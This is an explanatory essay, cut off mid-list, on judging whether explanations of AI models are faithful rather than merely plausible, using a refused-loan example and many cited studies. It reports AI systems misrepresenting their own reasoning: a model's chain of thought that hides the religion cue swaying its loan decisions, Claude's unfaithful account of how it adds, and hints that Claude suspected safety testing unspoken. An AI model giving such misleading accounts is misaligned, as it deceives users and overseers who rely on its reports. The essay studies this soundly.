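# How to judge explanations of AI models without relying on human agreement

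## What makes an explanation of an AI model reliable?

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model produced a particular output, or of what its internal state represented while producing it. People need these explanations because developers do not write a modern model's rules by hand. Training sets a very large number of internal values from examples, and the finished model can perform well even when its developers cannot say why it gave one answer rather than another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges this about Claude, the company's language model (a program that writes text one word at a time).

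Different people want explanations for different purposes. Developers look for errors and biases, a doctor or judge must decide whether to rely on a recommendation, and a rejected loan applicant wants to know why. EU law gives that applicant some support. In a 2025 case about an automated credit refusal, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company in charge of the data must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". On its face, that wording rules out a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

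### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the example of a film review that reads "The movie was boring but visually ok". If a model classifies the review as negative, an attribution might give "boring" the highest score. A rationale selects the part of the input that mattered, without scoring it. Here, that might be just the word "boring".

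*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to score the words in an input. Some methods delete or mask one word at a time and record how much the output changes. Others fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. Scores for single words leave out relationships between words. In Sun's example, a model checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a passage of evidence. A high score for "Rodney" does not show that the model relied on the match between the name in the claim and the name in the evidence, so some methods score pairs of words or phrases instead.

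A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. One common form is the chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If John has 5 apples and gives 2 to Jane, the model writes that 5 − 2 = 3 and then answers "3". Other self-explanations come after the answer, when the model already has a conclusion to justify, which makes them look less safe than a chain of thought. But Sun points out that researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to get better answers, and using it as an explanation is a further step. A model may need the written steps to solve a problem and still use information that never appears in them.

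The newest kind of explanation describes activations. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one layer (one stage of its processing) and one position in the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a language model to turn activations into readable text. They gave Claude the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the activation at the end of that line. The description mentioned a rabbit, although Claude had not yet written the second line, which ends in "rabbit". The description is not part of the studied model's answer, so it can in principle reveal something that the model's answer and self-explanation both omit.

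### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loan applications that list each person's income, debts, job and postcode. The model denies one application, and the explanation given is "low income", but the model actually relied on the postcode. It would have approved the same application with a postcode from the other side of town, and would still have denied it if the person's income were twice as high.

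A loan officer reads that a model based its decision on the applicant's income. She accepts this because lenders normally look at income, but the model used the applicant's postcode. If she were given the true explanation, she would find it odd and might well conclude that the explanation software was faulty. She bases both judgements on her expectations about lending, and the model's actual behaviour has no influence on them.

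The mistake affects more than this one file because it becomes part of her mental model, her working picture of how the system behaves and when it fails. She now believes the system refuses people who earn too little, so she will not notice if it is turning down a whole district. The applicant forms the same wrong picture, takes a second job, applies again and gets the same refusal.

A counterfactual would have exposed the error. This is a changed version of an input that someone uses to see whether the output changes, in this case the same application with a different postcode.

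A model's chain of thought can fail to cite a factor that sways its decision as a reason. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such factors in seven language models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions, using pairs of inputs meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, two loan applications had identical finances and differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, and its reasoning mentioned religion in neither case. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected the first application, but said good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the second.

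A loan officer who saw only one of those answers would have found nothing wrong with it. The single pair is weak evidence, though, because the model answered each version once and some flips could be chance. The total over 2,500 applications is stronger evidence. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, an imbalance far too large to be chance. The effect is small and leaves most decisions unchanged, but where the decision flipped, the stated reasons usually omitted religion, with only 12.4% of the responses citing it as a factor.

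### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents what the model did or how it behaves. Plausibility is how well it fits what people already believe or find convincing. Both terms were already in use, often without a clear distinction, when *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) called on the field to keep them separate. An explanation can have both qualities, either one, or neither. The table shows these four combinations for the loan, as the officer who expects income to matter would see them.

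| What the model relied on | Explanation | Faithful? | Plausible to the officer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | "Low income" | Yes | Yes |
| Postcode | "Low income" | No | Yes |
| Postcode | "Postcode" | Yes | No |
| Postcode | "The application arrived on a Tuesday" | No | No |

The explanation "low income" is faithful in one case and unfaithful in the other. The officer can't tell which one she has by reading it, however carefully she does so.

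Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel computations, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. Asked how it reached 95, Claude answers that it carried the 1. That explanation is plausible but, as far as the tracing shows, unfaithful. A faithful one would sound strange to anyone who learned addition at school. Anthropic suggests this mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums in its head without such a guide. An explanation can also be both plausible and faithful. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that its internal computation included the intermediate step in its written reasoning, the square root of 64. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it gives better evidence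 that the two parallel computations exist than that no carrying takes place anywhere.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst of the four outcomes. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Plausibility is still useful for some purposes. As Agarwal and colleagues note, a student who asks for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. If the model had memorised the answer, a faithful explanation would not show the student how to calculate it.

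The table simplifies both plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility depends on the reader, so a lawyer experienced in housing discrimination might find "postcode" a more believable reason than "low income", although the model is the same. Faithfulness does not vary between readers, but it does come in degrees. If the model gives the postcode most of the weight and income a little, "low income" is a poor explanation but not wholly false. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation loses information by simplifying, so one can always find an input on which it is wrong. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

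The definition of faithfulness also covers both what the model did internally and how it behaves, and an explanation can be accurate about one but not the other. Suppose the model estimates the applicant's income from the postcode, ignores the figure on the form, and refuses the application because its own estimate is low. "Low income" then describes a real internal step, but it is misleading about the model's behaviour because a higher figure on the form would not change the decision.

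### The missing answer key

Checking whether an explanation is faithful would require a list of the model's real reasons to compare it with, and usually no such list exists. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to write the list would not need the explanation. A loan officer's own judgment can't replace the list either. If she marked the parts of an application that should decide a loan, she would mark income, which would be the wrong answer for a model that relied on something else.

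Outsiders often have no access to the internals of commercial models, but even a company that can record every number inside its own model may still not know why the model behaves as it does, because the numbers have to be interpreted. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the traced computation for a prompt of a few dozen words. Anthropic's announcement of its method for describing activations, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that nobody can directly check a description for accuracy, since nobody knows what the activation encodes. For example, some descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was undergoing a safety test when it had not said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not verify this directly, so they checked that signs of the suspicion appeared more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and less often after they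 rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

In special cases, researchers can get around the problem by planting a bias themselves, so that they know what a correct explanation should reveal. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote biases into the instructions given to Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model. In half of 80 test cases they told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and in the other half to state it. Their detection method caught 85% of the hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the stated ones. This is useful evidence about the method, but it is less clear how far such results apply to reasons that a model picked up in training without anyone intending it. Sun similarly objects that attempts to build an answer key for chains of thought remain tied to the tasks constructed for them.

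For the ordinary case, then, every test of faithfulness uses a stand-in, something observable that ought to go along with it. There are five main candidates for the standard an explanation should meet, and only the first makes human opinion the judge:

- Agreement: the explanation should match what people consider relevant or find convincing.
- Response to changed inputs: if the explanation names a part of the input as decisive, changing that part should change the output.
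- Prediction: as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put it, the explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.
- Decoding: a second model that sees only the description of an activation should be able to rebuild the activation from it.
- Domain facts: what the explanation claims should be consistent with the established facts and rules of the field in question, such as medicine or lending.

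An explanation can meet some of these standards and fail others. "Low income" does well on agreement, and probably on domain facts too, since income affects whether people repay. But it fails when someone raises the income on the form and the model still refuses the application. A prediction test may miss the error. If the model refuses people from certain postcodes, and those postcodes are also the poorer ones, an observer who believes "low income" will guess most decisions correctly and go wrong only on applicants such as a well-paid person in a poor district. The test will reveal that the explanation is false only if someone thought to include such applicants.

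## Why judge explanations by whether people agree with them, and what goes wrong?

The loan officer accepted "low income" because it fitted what she already believed about lending. Researchers often test explanation methods in much the same way, though more organised. They ask people which parts of an input should matter, then score a method by how closely its explanations match those answers.

### The case for agreement

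Explanations are for people, so an accurate one that nobody can follow is not much use. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and plausible to be intelligible, because plausibility affects how people make sense of things. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also keeps plausibility as a goal, on the grounds that it helps people accept and interpret explanations.

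Agreement is also practical to measure. Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons, but a radiologist can outline a tumour and a reader can underline the words that make a review negative. Once researchers have collected these human rationales, a computer can score any number of explanation methods against them.

A match may also be evidence about the model. Suppose a model grades brain tumours, and a heatmap (a coloured overlay that shows which regions of the image scored highest) falls on the tumour. Perhaps the model has learned to use the tumour rather than some irrelevant mark on the scan. But this follows only if the heatmap is faithful. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) recounts a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some heatmaps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in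 a picture without using the model. Such a heatmap could fall on the tumour whatever the model had learned.

Some recent evidence supports using agreement to judge explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and counted the edit as faithful if the decision did change. Larger models produced faithful edits more often, and their edits also fell more often on the evidence that people had marked. But when a prompt used rationales to guide the edits, the results were closer to the human rationales and less faithful. Higher agreement is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is more faithful.

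### How researchers score agreement

One common kind of score measures the overlap between the fields a person marks and the fields an explanation method marks. For example, if the loan officer marks income and debts as the fields that should decide a loan, and the method marks income and job, they overlap only on income.

Overlap = fields that both marked ÷ fields that either marked = 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33

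Identical selections would score 1. In the refused application, the model relied on the postcode. The explanation "low income" selects one of the officer's two fields and nothing else, so it scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. The true explanation, "postcode", selects neither of the officer's fields, so it scores 0 ÷ 3 = 0. The score is calculated only from the officer's selection and the explanation's selection, without using the model.

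For images, researchers can compare regions in the same way or use a simpler measure. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) measures the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the region a person outlined (XAI is short for explainable AI). The "pointing game" uses only the highest-scoring point in the image and counts a hit if that point is inside the outlined region. This is lenient, since a heatmap can put most of its weight on the background and still get a hit. Researchers can also ask people to rate how well each explanation matches their own judgement, which requires no outlines.

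Comparing an explanation with a reference doesn't always measure agreement with people, because the reference may not come from human opinion. In its catalogue of metrics, DFKI, a German AI research centre, says the comparison tests plausibility if people supplied the reference, and fidelity (roughly, faithfulness) if the way researchers generated the data uniquely determines the correct rationale. For example, researchers might make artificial images in which only a red dot predicts the label. A model that labels them all correctly must be using the dot, so the dot is the correct rationale.

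In the review by Nauta and colleagues, 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation (38%) used plausibility, according to Jin and colleagues. Researchers probably rely on informal agreement more often than that figure suggests. Of the 312 papers in the review that introduced a new explanation method, one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look reasonable, and only one in five involved a study with users. The papers date from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots made self-explanations common.

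### Six premises

Jin and colleagues examine six premises behind using plausibility as a standard. Three are about what plausible explanations are supposed to achieve, and the other three are about why people find the standard natural.

Jin and colleagues argue that people can understand an explanation that isn't plausible, though they accept that plausible explanations are often easier to understand. In their example, a model distinguishes bees from flies. A heatmap over the features by which people recognise a bee is easy to follow, while one over some vague region leaves the viewer guessing. But a heatmap over the flower is also easy to follow if a line of text says that the flower's features drove the decision, although nobody would identify an insect that way. The flower explanation would get a lower agreement score, even though it exposes a fault in the model.

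A plausible explanation doesn't necessarily reveal the model's inner workings. Plausibility scores compare an explanation with a human reference, while faithfulness scores compare it with the model. Jin and colleagues argue that, for any given explanation, neither score carries information about the other. This seems too strong when a model learned from human-labelled examples, because what people mark and what the model uses then partly share an origin. Even then, someone would have to measure how closely the two are related, which an agreement score alone can't do.

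Jin and colleagues distinguish trust in a particular answer from trust in the system as a whole. A convincing explanation raises trust in the answer, but if the answer turns out to be wrong, the user may stop trusting the system altogether. They call a convincing explanation of a wrong decision a misleading explanation. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same danger as the "white box paradox". A misleading explanation can be faithful to the model. If a model bases its grade on the tumour but gets the grade wrong, a heatmap over the tumour is accurate, and it may still persuade a doctor to accept the wrong grade.

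Jin and colleagues prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person and a model together can't outperform the better of the two working alone. This is their reply to the objection that persuasive explanations do some good when the model is more accurate than its users, since those users should accept its answers more often.

Suppose, for example, that a doctor grades 80% of scans correctly and a model grades 85% correctly. She accepts the model's answer on 70% of scans and uses her own on the rest. If the explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, the pair get 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 80% = 83.5% right. Because this is a weighted average, it can't exceed 85%, however often she accepts the model's answer. The pair reach 85% only if she accepts every answer, in which case her own grading adds nothing.

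Now suppose the explanations are more convincing when the model is right, so that she accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Accepted right answers make up 0.9 × 85% = 76.5% of all scans. She decides another 19% herself and gets 80% of those right, which adds 15.2 points and brings the total to 91.7%. So it helps a great deal if explanations are more plausible when the model is right. This calculation assumes that her accuracy is the same on every scan and that she either adopts the model's answer or ignores it. The theorem makes similar simplifying assumptions, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that real doctors may do something in between.

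Plausibility seems like the right standard partly because people treat human explanations as the correct answers. This makes sense for the model's predictions, since a tumour classifier is supposed to reach the grade that an expert would. But the explanation is supposed to describe the classifier. Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there whether or not the astronomer expected it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also objects that agreement metrics rest on prior knowledge that is independent of the model.

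Developers can make explanations more plausible without improving them, though people often assume otherwise. The result depends on what they change. If they keep the explanation method fixed and train the model until its heatmaps fall on the tumours, the model may be better because it has learned to use sensible features, but the explanation method is the same as before. If they keep the model fixed and pick the method with the most plausible heatmaps, the model is no better, and its wrong answers also come with more convincing explanations. A low plausibility score is just as hard to interpret. Nauta and colleagues, drawing on work by Gilpin and colleagues, point out that an explanation that looks unreasonable may mean that the model reasons badly or that the method describes it badly, and nobody can tell which by looking.

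The remaining premise is that a convincing explanation indicates a correct conclusion. People rely on this when they deal with one another, and regard someone who argues convincingly for a falsehood as dishonest. But developers have not built explanation methods so that convincing explanations indicate correct predictions. In earlier tests on two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no statistical difference in plausibility between the explanations of correct and incorrect predictions.

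### What the medical data show

Jin and colleagues tested parts of this argument on data from their earlier studies. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans and graded the tumours as high or low. They gave a first judgement, saw the model's answer with a heatmap, then gave a final judgement and rated from 0 to 10 how well the heatmap matched their clinical judgement.

| Doctor's final grade | Decisions | Mean plausibility rating | Median |
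| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the model's | 649 | 6.45 | 7 |
| Different from the model's | 95 | 3.82 | 4 |

The difference is statistically significant, and an analysis that adjusted for how easy each scan was also found that plausible explanations increased agreement. But I don't think this settles which caused which. A doctor who had already reached the same grade as the model counts as agreeing with it, and she may have rated the heatmap higher because it supported her grade. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which doctors accepted the model's answer and which would have given it anyway, and they call the evidence indirect.

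The second analysis covered 16 explanation methods and 370 cases from tumour-grading models that were right about 89% of the time. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility was high, the model gave the correct answer a low probability, and the gap between the two numbers was large. Methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations, and the correlation was strong. This is partly arithmetic, because a method that raises every plausibility score will push more wrong answers over the threshold. The result is still informative, because the correlation might not have appeared if the more plausible methods had produced convincing heatmaps only for correct answers. Jin and colleagues saw the same tendency among the five most faithful methods, but five are too few for a proper test.

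They also compared 12 methods on the tumour task and on a second task, classifying knee injuries, where the models were right only about 70% of the time. The methods' plausibility scores on the two tasks were only moderately correlated, and were lower for the knee task. A developer therefore can't assume that the most plausible method on one task will be the most plausible on another.

### Explanations built to look fair

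The misleading explanations in the tumour study arose by accident, but someone could also produce them on purpose. A bank whose model refuses people by postcode could build many simple imitations of that model, discard any that use postcode, and publish one that uses income and debts instead. If the refused postcodes are also the poorer ones, this imitation could still reproduce most of the model's decisions. The loan officer marked income and debts, so the explanation would get a perfect overlap score of 1.

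Aïvodji and colleagues named this practice "fairwashing" in 2019. Jin and colleagues cite their work alongside a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who used misleading explanations to manipulate how much 47 law students trusted a model. Testing whether people agree with an explanation doesn't protect against this kind of deception, because a deceiver can design the explanation to match what people expect.

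### Keeping human judgement out

Jacovi and Goldberg propose that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of how good an explanation is nor "gold labels", which are answers that people have marked as correct. The ban on human judgement follows from the lack of an answer key to check explanations against. Gold labels are a problem because an explanation method should describe a model's mistakes as accurately as its successes. The labels record what the model should have done, so a test that uses them favours methods that make the model look sensible.

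They would also exclude measures of how well people perform with an explanation's help. Suppose a method highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

This rule applies only to judging faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that performance matters when judging whether an explanation is useful. The rule also allows people to take part in prediction tests, because the model's behaviour determines whether their predictions are right.

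### What readers take an explanation to mean

Even a faithful explanation can misinform people if they misunderstand it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) studies systems in which a selector picks some words from the text and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had regarded the selected words as faithful by construction, because the predictor sees nothing else.

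However, the selector has read the whole text and may in effect have made the decision already. It could then encode the answer in the positions of the words it picks, for example by choosing words from the start of the text for "positive" and from the end for "negative". To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another model on the positions of the selected words alone. On one set of film reviews it reached 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the positions carried information about the answer, though it doesn't prove that the predictor used them.

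A selector's output could also conceal an awkward reason behind an innocent one. One invented film review reads: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector treats "Iran" as a sign of a negative review, so that replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the decision positive. But the selector learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so it passes on only "disappointed". Because the predictor receives only that word, a reader would think the system made an understandable mistake about it, when the system actually based its decision on the country.

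Jacovi and Goldberg explain such cases with two terms from social science. Causal attribution identifies the steps that led to the decision, and social attribution is the purpose or intention that people read into those steps. A reader who sees "disappointed" naturally assumes that the system picked it as a fair summary of the review. They call an explanation "human-aligned" if the system's real behaviour fits the intention that people attribute to it.

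Their remedy is to have the model decide on the full text first. The selector then picks words that support the decision, and a final check confirms that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. People can now correctly read the selected words as supporting evidence, but not as a complete list of reasons. In the Iran example, "disappointed" might pass the check if it is enough on its own to produce a negative decision, and the reader would still not learn about "Iran".

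Jacovi and Goldberg argue against trying to make explanations more plausible, even when they are as implausible as a secret code of word positions. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and only the one giving the explanation has persuasion as a goal. Jacovi and Goldberg even call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a system that makes a wrong decision sound right is closer to lying than to making an innocent mistake.

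This does bring people back into the evaluation, since only readers can show what they take a highlighted word to mean. But researchers ask them what they think the word tells them about the model, not whether they agree with the model's reason. Researchers can then check the answers against how the system works.

### Agreement as a signal

Jin and colleagues recommend against plausibility as a criterion for explanation methods, but they would still measure how well it serves a specific use, such as spotting wrong predictions. If implausible explanations tend to accompany wrong answers, a doctor can treat an odd heatmap as a warning. In their test of 16 methods on tumour grading, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision was only around 0.3 to 0.4. Plausibility therefore gives some warning of errors, but a doctor who relied on plausibility would miss many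 of them and question many correct answers.

For bias detection, researchers can plant a misleading cue in the training data and check whether explanations reveal it. Jin and colleagues cite two such studies. In a study of chest X-rays by Susu Sun and colleagues, two of six methods were highly sensitive to the planted cue. Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods they tested on five image tasks detected such cues only some of the time. This use reverses the usual scoring, because an explanation is most valuable when it differs from the expert's.

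Jin and colleagues limit the proposal to uses of this kind and don't extend it to understandability, transparency or trustworthiness. A limit is necessary because a method could flag wrong answers extremely well and still be unfaithful, as in the random punctuation example. They therefore want developers to test every method for faithfulness, count its misleading explanations, and label it for particular uses, as a drug label lists what a medicine is for.

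### The argument over self-explanations

Most of this work concerns heatmaps and highlighted words. Self-explanations make the problem worse, because a language model produces fluent reasons for nearly anything. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper without experiments of its own, describes self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. It attributes the high plausibility partly to sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with or flatter users, and partly to training that rewards coherent and helpful answers. It also cites studies by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's self-explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

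Herrewijnen and colleagues object to the usual agreement scores even as measures of plausibility. A doctor may see a mistake in medical vocabulary that impresses a layperson, so the score depends on whom the researchers ask. On subjective questions, such as whether a post is hate speech, people with different backgrounds give different reasons for the same label. If researchers use only one human explanation as the reference, the others score lower, although they may be just as valid.

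They also want explanations to be actionable, meaning that they help someone make a better decision or take a suitable action. For example, a medical model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses, and the doctor would treat this text as an argument to examine before choosing one. They suggest experiments that compare people with and without self-explanations on accuracy, time, workload and the number of harmful overrides.

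I find the proposal reasonable for arguments about the patient, because a doctor can check whether a test result supports a diagnosis without knowing how the model produced the argument. It helps much less with questions about the model itself, such as whether it used the postcode, because an explanation that answers those is only useful if it is true. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They also doubt that existing tests can establish faithfulness for language models, so anyone who wants to audit a lender still needs a test that these researchers would consider reliable.

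## What do people come to believe about a model from its explanations?

Suppose a loan officer reads "low income" as the explanation for a refused application. She then expects the bank's model to approve a well-paid applicant from the same district, but the model will refuse that person too. Someone can catch her mistake by running the second application and comparing the result with what she expected, without having a list of the model's real reasons.

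### How researchers measure a mental model

Researchers can test people's mental models of an AI system by asking them to predict its outputs, name its weaknesses, or decide when to rely on it. For example, *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) examines whether explanations help users identify the limits of a system that answers questions about pictures. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another study, in which people predicted an AI's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and were paid according to how close their predictions were.

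A test of whether people rely on a model's answers partly measures their own skill, because someone who knows the subject will reject a wrong answer whatever she believes about the model. Asking people to predict the model's output, including its mistakes, comes closer to measuring what they believe about it.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could predict algorithms without any explanations. Each of 1,250 people saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 85% of the time on average when the algorithm used a concept that came readily to mind, formed a single idea, and was applied much as a person would apply it. When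 any of these conditions was not met, they averaged 54%.

The complexity of the algorithm mattered much less. People were right at least 79% of the time when predicting a neural network that ranked posts by severe toxicity, but no more than about 62% of the time when predicting an algorithm that counted first-person pronouns. So people can predict some models well before they read any explanation, and a study that tests only people who have read one can't measure how much it helped.

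Someone can predict a model's behavior well and still be wrong about how it works. Many participants who saw posts ranked purely by likes thought that retweets, replies or views affected the ranking. They still predicted well, because posts with many likes tend to have many retweets, replies and views too. Across the whole study, 8% of participants scored 80% or more on prediction but described the algorithm in a way that matched it weakly or not at all.

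### The illusion of explanatory depth

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be a poor guide to what they can do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

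| | Without self-explanation | With self-explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Participants' confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose by two percentage points. With so few participants, the true gain in accuracy could be somewhat larger or zero. Some explanations made individual predictions worse. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this explanation as persuasive but not diagnostic.

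In a related mistake, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

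Chromik, Eiband and colleagues found the same pattern with AI explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They gave non-technical users explanations of individual predictions and watched them try to work out how the model behaved in general. Across a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. A rating taken before such an examination is therefore likely to be too high. But the lower rating afterwards may not be accurate either, and it can't replace checking people's predictions of what the model will do.

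How well people feel they understand a model can differ from how well they perform, partly because an explanation can be easy to follow and still leave out what they need. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), when participants found an explanation easy, they understood its stated content better but were also more misled about what it left unstated. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who learns that cholesterol contributed most to a model's estimate of his heart attack risk. He may conclude that lowering his cholesterol alone would bring the estimate down enough. That wasn't part of the explanation, and the estimate may depend on combinations of factors.

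The loan officer makes a similar assumption when she reads "low income" on one file and treats it as a rule for all of them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests two further causes. People may feel they know anything they could easily look up or ask an AI about, and they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they regard its source as an authority.

### People assume the model thinks as they do

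The officer had expectations about the model before she read anything. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people first project their own beliefs onto an AI, as they do with strangers, and so assume it will decide as they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given. If it resembles their own explanation for a particular answer, they become more confident that the AI gave that answer.

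The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

P(answer | heatmap) = P(heatmap | answer) × P(answer) ÷ the sum of that product over all the possible answers

P(answer) is how strongly the person expected the answer before seeing the heatmap. P(heatmap | answer) is how likely she would be to produce that heatmap herself to justify the answer. In the theory, this probability decreases exponentially as the AI's heatmap and her own become less alike.

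Suppose a picture contains a toaster and a quill, and a viewer is 80% sure that the AI called it a toaster. The heatmap then highlights the area she would have marked for a quill. She thinks this heatmap is eight times as likely if the AI answered "quill" as if it answered "toaster". Multiplying her initial belief in each answer by the heatmap's relative likelihood gives 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 for the quill and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the toaster. Her belief in "quill" therefore rises from 20% to 1.6 ÷ 2.4, or about 67%.

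Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs and an image classifier that had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given it. One was always the true label. The other was the classifier's answer if that was wrong, or a label it was likely to confuse with the true one if the classifier was right. A control group of 41 saw only the photographs, and 46 others also saw heatmaps. Separate groups marked the regions they thought mattered for each label, which gave the researchers the human explanations that the theory requires.

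Without heatmaps, participants expected the AI to be correct in 73% of trials, although it was correct on only about a third of the photographs. This fits belief projection, because people would have labeled such easy pictures correctly themselves. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that participants believe image classifiers are usually right. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a task that people often get wrong. If people project their beliefs, they would expect the AI to make the same mistakes they do.

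Heatmaps helped people predict the AI's answers when it was wrong, raising the match between predictions and answers by 14 percentage points. When the AI was right, heatmaps lowered the match by about 3 points. Some correct answers came with odd heatmaps, which could make people doubt an answer they would otherwise have predicted. Heatmaps made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 photographs.

The average gain was 8 points, but it depends on how many of the classifier's errors the researchers included. If the same two effects held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, the average change would be 0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3, a loss of about 1 point. A study of mostly wrong answers therefore makes explanations look more helpful overall than they would be with an accurate model. The heatmaps would still help people spot an accurate model's errors, which may matter more than the average if those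 errors do serious harm.

The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's performance across photographs (0.86). Some of this correlation comes from people's starting beliefs, which Yang and colleagues measured in the control group. But the full theory predicted people's answers better than the starting beliefs alone did, so including the comparison of heatmaps improves the predictions.

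If people read written reasons in the same way, a plausible explanation doesn't change what the officer believes about the model. "Low income" is what she would have written on a refusal, so it confirms her assumption that the model decides as a lender would. "Postcode" may not correct her much either, because it doesn't resemble the reason she would give for any decision, and in the theory a reason that fits every answer equally badly leaves her beliefs unchanged. Applying the theory to written reasons goes beyond the evidence, since Yang and colleagues tested only heatmaps on images and say that text and tables need separate studies.

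### What experts and laypeople trust

The officer might do better if someone told her how faithful each explanation was. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tried this with 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. They used three tasks and controlled who knew the subject:

- **Male or female monarch butterflies:** the researchers taught the students the difference but not the doctors.
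- **Monarch or viceroy butterflies:** they taught both groups.
- **Pneumonia or collapsed lung on chest X-rays:** they taught neither group, so the doctors were the experts.

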